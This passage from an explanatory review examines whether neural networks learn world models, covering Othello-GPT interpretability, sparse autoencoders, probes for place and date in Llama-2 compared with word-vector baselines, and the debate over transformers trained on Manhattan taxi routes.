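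Singh and colleagues ran a finer experiment to test whether the neurons do what their trees describe. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make the move legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They switched off the neurons for one pattern and measured how the move's probability changed in positions with only that pattern and, as a control, in positions with only the other.

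| Effect on the move's probability | All 60 squares | Control | 48 outer squares | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 29% of cases | 9% | 34% | 8% |
| Falls below 1% of its original value | 6% of cases | 1.5% | 8% | 0.8% |

Singh and colleagues describe the effect as roughly 5 to 10 times as strong as in the control. That holds only for the threshold measures, and only after they left out the 12 squares around the centre, where the results had been poor. The move's probability dropped on average about twice as much as in the control. In most cases it kept more than a tenth of its original value, so other parts of the network must also support the move, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge.

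### What sparse autoencoders recovered

Othello-GPT is also a good test for sparse autoencoders, because researchers know which features they want to find. In 2024 Huben and colleagues trained an autoencoder on their own version of the network. Linear probes could read 180 properties of the board from the network, such as "C3 is empty" or "C3 is mine", with an AUROC above 0.9. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance.) Only 9 of the 180 had a feature in the autoencoder that did as well. All nine concerned whether a square was empty, which does not require tracking any flips.

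The number rose to 33 when they used earlier layers and changed the autoencoder's design. Their network also played poorly, with illegal moves making up 5% of its top predictions, but another group soon reported very similar results on the original network.

The penalty on feature activity may explain the low count. If neighbouring discs often have the same colour, one feature for the whole group incurs a smaller penalty than a feature for each disc. Huben and colleagues found a feature that was active when all the discs from F2 to F6 were white. With group features like this, the autoencoder could represent most of the board without a feature for each square.

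Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, introduced two scores that separate these possibilities, and trained more than 500 autoencoders on the Othello network. *Coverage* looks for single features. It takes the best feature for each property of the board and averages the results:

coverage = average over properties g of [highest F1 that any one feature reaches for g]

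*Board reconstruction* labels each feature with every property that holds at least 95% of the time when the feature is active, then assembles a board from the labels of all active features.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, applied both scores to eight types of autoencoder. Coverage peaked at about 0.5, and their method of computing it allowed at most 0.67. At similar sparsity, the F1 for board reconstruction ranged from 0.46 to 0.94 across the eight types. The best autoencoders therefore capture most of the board, which revises the 2024 finding. Single features match single squares less well than probes do, but much of the missing information is in combinations of features. However, the autoencoders use many features to describe the board, with around 220 active at a time for 64 squares.

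Autoencoders can also show what changes from layer to layer. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that early layers capture fixed properties such as the board's edges, and deeper layers capture changes to the discs. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained transcoders on a six-layer network for a smaller 6×6 board and fitted decision trees to their features. The trees matched 58.1% of the features almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99) in the first layer, but only 1.8% in the last.

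This result may not conflict with Singh and colleagues' apparently opposite finding, because the two studies used different networks and standards, and Zhang's trees could also use information about earlier moves. Many of Zhang's simple early features only record facts about the input, such as that nobody has played on a given square yet. Neither study explains how the layers in between use such facts to compute who owns each disc.

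Zhang also changed individual features to see whether the network uses them. In one position, Zhang swapped the feature for the latest move with the feature for another possible move. The probability of a reply that is legal only after that other move rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. In the fifth layer, Zhang switched off nine features related to an opponent's disc, and the probability of a move that the disc makes illegal rose from 0.02% to 7.4%. Switching off an unrelated feature had no such effect. All of Zhang's interventions used a single game, so they show that some features matter but not how many.

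### Two sets of rules in one network

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained eight-layer transformers on equal mixtures of ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, only the two discs at the ends of a flanked line flip, so the same moves can lead to different boards. The network used nearly the same directions to represent the board in both games. Editing the board in one game with a probe trained on the other worked almost as well as using the matching probe. This suggests that the network's board is not just a by-product of rules specific to Othello, in which case the network might have needed a separate board for each game.

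The network still has to distinguish the games when a move is legal in only one of them. Chawla and colleagues traced this to the fourth layer's MLP, one attention head in the fifth layer and the fifth layer's MLP. They took move sequences that are legal in both games and measured the probability the network put on next moves that are legal in only one. Moves legal in ordinary Othello received 0.48 of that probability. By changing the activations along the path through these components, they could raise that share to 0.68 or lower it to 0.01. The same change to another head in the fifth layer had no effect.

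A second variant removes flanked discs instead of flipping them. Random games of this variant extremely rarely produce long move lists that are also legal in ordinary Othello. On such lists, probes read the ordinary Othello board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%. The network in effect treated these lists as ordinary Othello, the far likelier game, and keeping the variant's board accurate too would have done almost nothing to improve its performance in training.

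In a third experiment, both games had the same rules, but one used scrambled tokens for the squares. The board directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 before a rotation and 0.98 after it. Random directions reached 0.68 after the same procedure.

These results extend the finding about the board to new rules and new tokens, though only for one network design and two games at a time. They do not show how the network computes the flips.

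### How often the network breaks the rules

The 0.01% error rate that Li and colleagues reported counts only the network's top prediction. When Cao and colleagues had the original network generate 1,000 games by drawing each move at random from its predicted probabilities, 885 games contained only legal moves. With 58 generated moves per game, that implies that about 0.2% of moves were illegal.

They also calculated the risk from the network's probabilities. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gives to all illegal moves at each turn, then

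risk by turn t = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₜ)

The average accumulated risk of an illegal move reached 7.1% near the end of the game. This covers all moves up to that point, so the risk on a single late move is much lower. The average leaves out games in which an illegal move had already occurred, which helps explain why it is below the 11.5% of games that contained one.

Cao and colleagues then tested whether illegal moves can be detected from the activations. They took legal games and replaced one move with a move onto an occupied square, a move that flanks nothing, or a move that only the other player could make. A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. They report no baseline for this probe, and some of the illegal moves could be detected from the list of moves alone, since it shows which squares are already occupied.

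They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples. It measures how far the activations z move from one turn to the next:

step length = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

Steps tend to be shorter than usual around an illegal move. The detector compares the steps just before a move with those from that move onwards, after correcting for the stage of the game. Its AUROC was 0.68 on the original activations and 0.75 when the researchers measured the steps between the features of one type of autoencoder. With the threshold they chose for the original activations, the detector caught about two thirds of the illegal moves but flagged more than a third of the legal ones. The researchers had inserted these illegal moves, so it is unclear how well the detector would catch the network's own mistakes.

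### How much of the mechanism is known

The mechanism is only partly known. Singh and colleagues reproduced the finding that many neurons in the later layers apply local rules to the board to find legal moves. The claim that the model also computes the board itself with a bag of local rules is better treated as a narrower one. Researchers have traced one such rule closely, and it explains about a fifth of one change on one square, while attention seems to carry ownership forward more uniformly. Lin and colleagues proposed rebuilding Othello-GPT by hand from the rules they discovered. If that worked, it would be much stronger evidence than more examples of single neurons.

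### Whether a bag of rules is a world model

People who disagree about whether a network has a world model often mean different things by the term. Chawla and colleagues use it for an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state. They distinguish this from a model of how the state changes, which a network with such a representation could still lack.

The best argument against calling Othello-GPT's rules a world model is that Othello has one rule for flipping discs, which is the same for every square and direction. Anyone who understands it can apply it to parts of the board they have never thought about. The network's rule for A4 works in only one column and doesn't account for who owns the discs, and later layers have to correct its mistakes. With 25 million parameters, the network has room for thousands of such rules. It could be almost perfect on ordinary games without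 having learned the general flipping rule, and then fail in unusual positions that its narrow rules don't cover. A version trained on championship games does treat the same board differently depending on which moves led to it.

The best argument that Othello-GPT has a world model is that it is modular in the way Nanda expects of a network with one. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he describes many early circuits computing one shared board and many later circuits using it. When Singh and colleagues deleted the directions that a linear probe used to read the board from the sixth layer, a newly trained linear probe was only 33% accurate, down from 99.4%, so there seems to be no second linear copy of the board. Editing the network's internal board also changes its predicted moves correctly, even for boards that no legal game can reach. Shortcuts from past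 moves straight to legal moves would not explain this.

Local rules may also be the natural way to do this computation in eight layers. If an ordinary program that checks squares one by one checked them all at once instead, it would also look like many separate local checks. The 1,036 patterns that make a move legal all follow from one short rule, even if the network has to store them separately.

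The second argument is stronger if a world model is a representation of the state that the network uses for its predictions. Othello-GPT has such a representation, however it computes it. The evidence for local rules counts against the more ambitious claim that the network has learned the general rule for flipping discs. Li and colleagues' test with games that never open at C5 cannot settle whether it has learned that rule, because the same local patterns occur after other openings. A better test would remove every training game in which a disc on A4 flips the discs below it, and check whether the network gets those flips right from what it has learned about other columns.

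## Places and dates in language models

The moves of an Othello game determine the board, so Othello-GPT could in principle work out everything it represents from its input. But the words "Canary Islands" don't contain a latitude, so a language model that can supply one must have learned it from its training text. The model may have learned a map, or it may have learned many loose associations, such as that the Canary Islands and Seville both tend to occur near Spanish words, which a probe might itself turn into coordinates.

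### Six lists of names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, Meta's family of language models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They compiled six lists: 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States, 19,838 in New York City, 37,539 historical figures with their year of death, 31,321 songs, films and books with their release dates, and 28,389 newspaper headlines. They trained linear probes to predict the coordinates or date from the activations at each entry's last token.

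The probe scores are R² values, which measure the share of variation explained. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than guessing the average. For world coordinates, R² was 0.88 with the smallest Llama-2 and 0.91 with the largest. For year of death, it was 0.79 to 0.84. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did little better. Asking the model for the coordinates made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

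Gurnee and Tegmark noted that these scores could be misleading. If the model's only information about location were a separate feature for each country, such as "is in France", a linear probe could still multiply each feature by that country's coordinates, add up the results and produce a decent map. The geometry would then come from the probe's training labels rather than from the model.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probe by leaving one country at a time out of its training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee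 and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real spatial representation, since the model could also have features for larger regions that cross borders. Leaving out a century raised the error for dates only from 0.115 to 0.119.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" found single neurons whose activations tracked location or date across different kinds of names. It concluded that language models learn more than superficial statistics and have "basic ingredients of a world model".

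### Older maps from word statistics

Researchers had extracted maps from text long before there were large language models. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) began with the idea that "cities that are located together are debated together". They took articles from three American newspapers and counted how often each word appeared in each paragraph. They then used latent semantic analysis, a standard technique, to compress the counts into a vector of 300 numbers per word. Cities that appeared in similar contexts got similar vectors, even if no paragraph mentioned both. Finally, they arranged 50 cities on a plane, placing those with similar vectors close together. The correlation with the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. Gatti and colleagues (2022) point out in *Spatial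 representations without spatial computations* that such a map has no fixed orientation, so north and south could be swapped.

A probe doesn't have that limitation, because the coordinates in its training examples fix the direction of north. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to locate 3,527 cities from the activations of five early transformers. They also trained probes on Word2Vec, a set of *static word embeddings*, which are fixed vectors, one per word, learned from which words occur together. No network processes the context in which a word appears. Linear probes on Word2Vec had 50% less error than probes trained on shuffled coordinates, and those on the best transformer, the larger version of BERT, had 56% less. With nonlinear probes, Word2Vec did better, with a reduction of 67% compared with 59%. The average errors were 2,500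 to 5,000 kilometres, and Liétard and colleagues concluded that all these models held only limited geographic knowledge.

Gurnee and Tegmark answered that most of the earlier work had covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They added that the largest model Liétard and colleagues tested had 345 million parameters, about 1/200 as many as the largest Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark's own scores show that model size matters a great deal. But they did not test static word vectors on their new lists, so readers could not tell how much of an R² of 0.91 came from word associations.

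### The same lists without the language model

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) made this comparison with the same lists of world places and historical figures, the same split into training and test names, and the same kind of linear probe, but replaced the activations with static word vectors. For names of several words, Barenholtz averaged their vectors. Probes on three widely used sets of vectors reached an R² of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59 for places, and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Barenholtz also repeated the original experiment with Llama-2-7B and got 0.87 for places and 0.78 for year of death, reproducing the published scores.

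Some of the associations behind the static scores are easy to recognise. The vectors of eastern place names were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those of western names were closer to words like "ucla" and "purdue". Southern names were closer to "dengue" and "mozambican". A probe can combine hundreds of such hints to estimate a place's coordinates, even though none of these words gives them directly.

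Averaged word vectors have an obvious handicap. They cannot tell apart two people or places with the same name, and the average for "Carl Sagan" mixes in every other Carl. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article, learned mainly from the words around links to that article. These vectors cover 89% of the places and 63% of the figures. On the names they cover, the results were:

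| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
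| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

Llama-2-7B scores 0.89 for latitude and the article vectors score 0.79, so the model achieves about half of the possible improvement over the vectors, (0.89 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79) = 0.48. For year of death, the scores are 0.82 and 0.80, so it achieves only a tenth, (0.82 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.10, and the difference between the two scores is within the margin of error.

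For places, R² understates the language models' advantage. Barenholtz describes the article vectors as matching Pythia-2.8B, which is true of R², but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² is based on squared errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent can offset better accuracy on most of the others. By median error, even the small Pythia model locates a typical place far more accurately than any of the static vectors, and Llama-2 is more accurate still.

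The article vectors also have an unfair advantage, as Barenholtz acknowledges. Each one belongs to a person or place that someone has already identified, whereas Llama-2 has to identify it from the name alone. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, as does the list of places. Barenholtz presents them as an existence proof that fixed associations with the right person or place are enough for most of the probe's score.

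### Countries and centuries

Barenholtz then examined what the language models' extra accuracy consists of by comparing them with a predictor that is given each place's true country and always guesses that country's average coordinates. This predictor reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2-7B. On a list that covers the whole world, therefore, R² mostly measures whether a probe gets the country right. Replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for the place's country removes all detail within countries, yet it raised R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

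To measure detail within countries, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true values and correlated what was left. A predictor that gives only the country would score 0. Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. For year of death, no representation ordered people within a century with a correlation above 0.12. Llama-2's median error on that list was 95 years, which is fairly good for a span of nearly 2,800 years but too large to order people well within a century.

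Barenholtz concludes that the advantage is mostly coarse sorting, which richer word associations could also provide, and that it is smallest where a map would matter most. However, one of the paper's experiments weakens this conclusion for places. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear function of the country could predict, then trained a new probe on the remainder. The correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe was fitted to minimise error over the whole world, where differences between countries matter most, so it captured the finer information poorly. Llama-2 holds considerably more of this information than the figures of 0.35 and 0.23 suggest.

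Static vectors explain only part of the correlations, which fell to 0.46 and 0.39 when Barenholtz also removed whatever static vectors could predict beyond the country. What remains may still not be a map in the ordinary sense, because a model that sorts cities into states or provinces would also order them within a country, and the comparison controls only for country.

A harsher test left each of five continents out of the probes' training data in turn, and every representation did worse than guessing the average. Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 on a random split. A probe trained without the Americas misplaced locations there by a median of 152 degrees of longitude.

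A linear world map that can be read directly should have passed this test, so the result is evidence against one. A map of another shape is still possible, because longitude is a loop and no straight direction in activation space can represent a loop. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports signs that one text-embedding model treats longitude as circular. Time does not loop, and when Barenholtz left out whole periods of history, Llama-2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below zero. The language models' advantage is small, but it does not come from sorting people into familiar centuries.

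### What the spelling gives away

A simple predictor does not even need word associations. Garg computed baselines for all six lists from spelling alone, by counting every sequence of two to four characters in a name. This predictor's only information about the world comes from the names used to train the probe. Spelling can still indicate location, because about a quarter of the names in the world places list include a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

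| List | Floor from spelling | Published R², 7B / 70B | Share of headroom, 7B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.84 | 46% / 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 75% / 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 21% / 54% |

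For world places, spelling does slightly better than any of the averaged word vectors. The comparison is loose because Garg also allowed nonlinear predictors, but it shows that the averaged vectors are not the strongest baseline. Spelling and word associations probably carry partly different information, so a predictor that uses both should score higher than one that uses either alone.

The published probes for the world and the United States still score far above the floor, but those for New York City do not. The smallest model's score of 0.22 is below the floor, and the largest model's 0.36 is within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37). Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that big enough models might form detailed maps of single cities, because the largest model had its biggest relative lead on the New York list. Garg's result leaves no evidence for such a map in Llama-2, because larger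 models may just be better at using borough names and street numbers. The original study had already given reason to doubt such a map. When the probe's training data left out a whole borough, the largest model's error was 0.433, not far from the 0.5 of random guessing.

The strongest result is for songs, films and books, which received less attention than the map. Their release dates are hard to infer from their names, partly because none of the artists and authors in the test set appear in the training set. Even the smallest Llama-2 model recovers 75% of the headroom. Barenholtz did not test static vectors on this list, so how well they would do is unknown.

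### Why word statistics contain a map

In February 2026, a mathematical theory explained why such different methods keep finding maps. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, assume that how often two place names occur together depends only on how common each name is and how far apart the places are:

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

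Here P(i) is the frequency of name i, P(i, j) is the frequency with which i and j appear in the same stretch of text, and C is some function of the distance between the two places. The assumption is a symmetry because moving both places by the same amount doesn't change the distance between them, so C stays the same.

Methods like Word2Vec in effect take a table of how often each pair of words occurs together and keep its strongest patterns. When the entries for place names depend only on the distance between the places, these patterns are waves across the map. The strongest wave varies slowly, for example from low in the west to high in the east, and weaker ones vary faster. Each name's vector lists the heights of these waves at its location.

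A linear probe can then recover the location by adding up the waves. In the simplest case, places lie evenly along a line whose two ends join, and their positions x run from −1 to 1. The probe's weights reproduce a well-known series:

x = (2/π) × (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

The first wave alone gives an R² of 0.61, the first three give 0.83 and the first ten give 0.94. A probe can therefore recover coordinates quite accurately from compressed co-occurrence counts alone.

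Karkada and colleagues checked the theory on the 48 contiguous US states. They computed the patterns that would result if co-occurrence depended only on the distance between the states' centres, and found similar slow waves in word embeddings and in the activations of a language model. They also showed that the geometry doesn't depend on the names occurring together. After they deleted all co-occurrences between month names, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because hundreds of other words, such as "ski" and "hurricane", are tied to a season. They expect the same for geography. The proofs cover only static embeddings, and they note that the theory does not explain how language models adapt their representations to context.

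The theory helps both sides of the dispute. It supports Barenholtz by showing that word statistics alone should be enough to produce an accurate probe. But it also weakens the contrast between statistics and a map that framed Gurnee and Tegmark's study. If nearby places share contexts, a compressed record of those contexts is laid out like a map, so learning the statistics is a way of learning the map. Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth, and suggested that human mental maps can come from such patterns in language, from perception, or from both.

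Llama-2's extra precision is also real. Barenholtz's probes of its input embeddings, before any layer has processed the name, scored about as well as static word vectors, even after averaging over all the tokens of a name. The rest of the score, and the drop in median error from thousands of kilometres to 758 km, must come from how the layers process the name. The layers may only look up richer associations, but they add location information that the words alone do not supply.

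Later work has narrowed the claim. Others have reproduced the probe scores, and for countries, continents and centuries the models clearly hold more information than the spelling of a name or the average of its words. But a high R² can no longer be taken to show a coherent map rather than a collection of associations, since either would produce it. Gurnee and Tegmark guessed that the underlying structure was a mesh of reference points at several scales, from continents down to neighbourhoods. Barenholtz's results roughly suggest a hierarchy of regions, which is not very different.

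### Whether the models use the coordinates

In Othello, editing the board inside the network changed its moves almost perfectly. The equivalent evidence for places is much weaker.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran two small experiments on single neurons. They set one time neuron in Llama-2-7B to a range of values while the model completed sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19…". The predicted decade changed in all three cases. They also switched off two space neurons and listed the ten contexts in which the model's predictions worsened most. For one neuron, these were mostly sentences that continue with the name of a region, such as a description of Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in "Europe". For the other, they were mostly about climate. These results show that the neurons affect some predictions, but a neuron that represents "is in Europe" would produce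 the first list just as well as one that represents longitude.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, made the most direct test of whether a language model uses the coordinates of places. They asked the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo to complete sentences such as "Paris is located in the country of". In the middle of the network, they adjusted the activations at the city's name so that a probe read its coordinates more accurately. The share of correct answers rose by only 0.18 percentage points. When they adjusted the activations to make the probe less accurate, the share fell almost to zero. Chen and colleagues take this as proof that the model uses the coordinates, and attribute the tiny gain to the model already being near its best. But for this experiment they report no comparison with equally large changes in random directions, which might have lowered accuracy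 as much.

Chen and colleagues also changed the activations for Tokyo so that the probe read the coordinates of Buenos Aires. To get the model's answer for the country, they used a separate classifier trained on its last layer rather than the model's own next word. If the model worked out the country from the coordinates, the answer should have become Argentina. The scores for South American countries rose and those for Asian countries fell, but not by enough to change the answer. The coordinates may therefore contribute a little, while most of the information about the country is elsewhere in the activations.

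The evidence is better for dates. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, found a direction for a person's year of birth. Moving the activations along it made the model output a later or earlier year, depending on the direction and size of the change. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) tested questions that compare two people or places. Changing activations in the directions for birth year, death year or latitude affected the model's yes-or-no answers. Without any intervention, the model compared years correctly about 75% of the time, but latitudes only 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The questions covered only names for which the model had already given the right value, so it could give the latitudes of two places correctly and still do little better than chance at judging which was further north.

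## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: early findings of no world model

The best-known findings that a network lacks a world model come from two studies with Keyon Vafa as first author, one on taxi routes and one on planetary orbits. These findings have also led to follow-up work.

### Two tests for the same place

Networks that predict moves are commonly tested by counting how often their top prediction is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of Connect Four to show that a high score on this test doesn't require a world model. Players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. A program that ignores the game and gives each column a probability of 1/7 makes no mistakes until a column fills up. On a grid with 1,000 rows, it proposes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

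If two states differ, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other. That sequence may be long, so longer continuations can reveal differences that shorter ones miss. Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea, which comes from a classic theorem about formal languages.

Suppose two taxis leave the same corner for the same destination. One drives a block north and then a block east, and the other drives a block east and then a block north. Both are now at the same corner, so any continuation that is legal for one is legal for the other. The *compression* test checks whether the network treats the two routes as equivalent. It samples 30 continuations after the first route, and the pair passes only if the network gives every move in all of them a probability above 1% after the second route.

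The *distinction* test checks whether the network distinguishes between taxis at different corners. Suppose one taxi can drive three blocks north, but the other's street ends after two. "North" is legal for both, so that move alone doesn't distinguish them, but the network should accept "north, north, north" only for the first taxi. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the network makes.

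### The map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route was a list of tokens giving the origin, the destination and then compass directions. They trained one transformer on the shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths ("noisy" routes), and one on random walks.

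The first network found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. All three did well on the older tests and worse on at least one of the new ones:

| | Shortest routes | Noisy routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear probe for current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
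| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, detours at 1% of moves | 0.66 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, detours at 10% of moves | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, detours at 75% of moves | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |

For the detours, the researchers replaced some of each network's moves with the legal move it ranked lowest. A few replacements made routes fail for the two networks trained on efficient driving. For the network trained on random walks, routes failed only when most moves were replaced.

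The best-known result is a picture of the street map implied by each network's routes. Vafa and colleagues had each network generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, then reconstructed the map from them. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when no real street fit the route. Even for the random-walk network, the reconstructed map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others.

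Vafa and colleagues tested whether a sound map with occasional slips could produce this picture. They took correct routes and mislabelled a street in as many of them as the network had got wrong. The resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, and they concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true map. However, this control covers only isolated slips. A network that represents the streets equally well could produce a stranger map if it lost track of its position and continued as though it were at another corner.

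### The same tests on Othello

Vafa and colleagues also tested Li and colleagues' two original Othello networks. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for recall in the distinction test, while the one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 and 1.00. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each network's own moves, 5% of the championship network's games remained legal, compared with 97% for the network trained on synthetic games.

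A study often cited against world models therefore contains some of the best evidence for one. Using only the model's outputs, it shows that the Othello-GPT trained on random games treats different move orders that lead to the same board as equivalent, even if it computes that board with many local rules. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding*, Vafa suggests that random games help because they include bad moves that champions would never make.

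The championship network's score of zero probably exaggerates the problem. In random games, every legal move has a fairly high probability, but in championship games many are so poor that their probability is close to the 1% threshold. A small difference between two histories can then push a move below it. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) criticises such tests for relying on sensitive thresholds. But the championship network also failed the detour test, which has no threshold.

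Chatbots of the time could also solve a task without being consistent. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle that had a single solution, but it scored only 0.21 on compression, which tests whether a model treats two sets of clues as equivalent when they leave the same arrangements possible.

### A good map inside the taxi network

In the most direct reply to the taxi study, *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. They averaged the network's activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. They could then read the taxi's position by finding which intersection's average was closest to the network's current activations. This worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

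To test for a street map rather than just a list of places, they also trained eight linear probes, one per compass direction, to predict which intersection a move would lead to. At intersections left out of the training data, the probes were right 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% for probes trained on shuffled answers.

Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the network uses its representation of the taxi's position. In rides that were one move from the goal, they subtracted the direction for the taxi's actual intersection and added the direction for another intersection that was also one move from the goal, but on a different side. The network chose the right move for the new position in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when the researchers used the directions of random intersections and 0% without the edit.

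The network also has a "goal compass", a plane in activation space that encodes the direction of the destination. Removing it reduced the share of distant goals reached from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of moves were still legal. The network's ability to follow the streets is therefore partly separate from its ability to head for the goal.

### How a good map produces impossible streets

Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to the network's record of its own position, which would explain why its routes implied a bad map even if the network has a good one. The reconstruction used random pairs of intersections that were typically 32 moves apart, while training rides typically started 9 moves from their goal. Late in a long ride, when the goal is still distant, the signal for the current intersection weakens and noise in the other directions grows.

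The noise causes errors because the directions overlap. The network has more than 4,500 of them, and 90% of their variation lies in just 244 dimensions. When the correct signal is weak, another intersection's direction can become the strongest, and the network then favours moves that are legal there. Many of these errors are harmless, since intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. But when the two intersections allow different moves, the taxi may leave the map. Positions at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 from the goal made up 5.4% of the positions in these rides but 57% of the departures from the map. In rides like those used for training, such positions make up 0.1%.

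The compression test has a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, where both routes in a pair led to the same intersection. The activations identified that intersection correctly after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The low score therefore seems to come mostly from errors later in the ride rather than from a failure to represent that the routes had met.

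If this explanation is right, strengthening the position signal should repair the behaviour. When Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's direction after every move, the share of rides that left the map fell by about two thirds, from 8.5% to 2.7%. Success with detours rose only from 63% to 72%, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69, which are about a quarter and a third of the possible improvement. A weak position signal explains the impossible streets well, but it may not fully explain the other two results.

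The positive result is also limited to the network trained on random walks. In the networks trained on shortest and noisy routes, the same method read the position reliably for only 13% and 17% of intersections. Vafa and colleagues' probe had been right more than 90% of the time on these networks, so the simpler readout may partly explain these low figures. But teleportation also worked reliably for only 15% and 17% of intersections, compared with 94% in the random-walk network. The original conclusion still looks right for these two networks, which can find the shortest route without a map that would help them after a wrong turn.

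Other researchers have tried to fix this by changing the training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue that a transformer can always look back at earlier tokens, so nothing forces it to condense them into a single state. They add a second training goal, which is to make the network's next activations predictable from its current activations and the next token. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two small random-walk networks, this goal raised the street probe's accuracy from 82% to 95%, but compression only from 0.52 to 0.56. The choice of routes had a much larger effect. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training the network to predict several tokens ahead improved compression and robustness to detours on the shortest-route data.

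### The inductive bias probe

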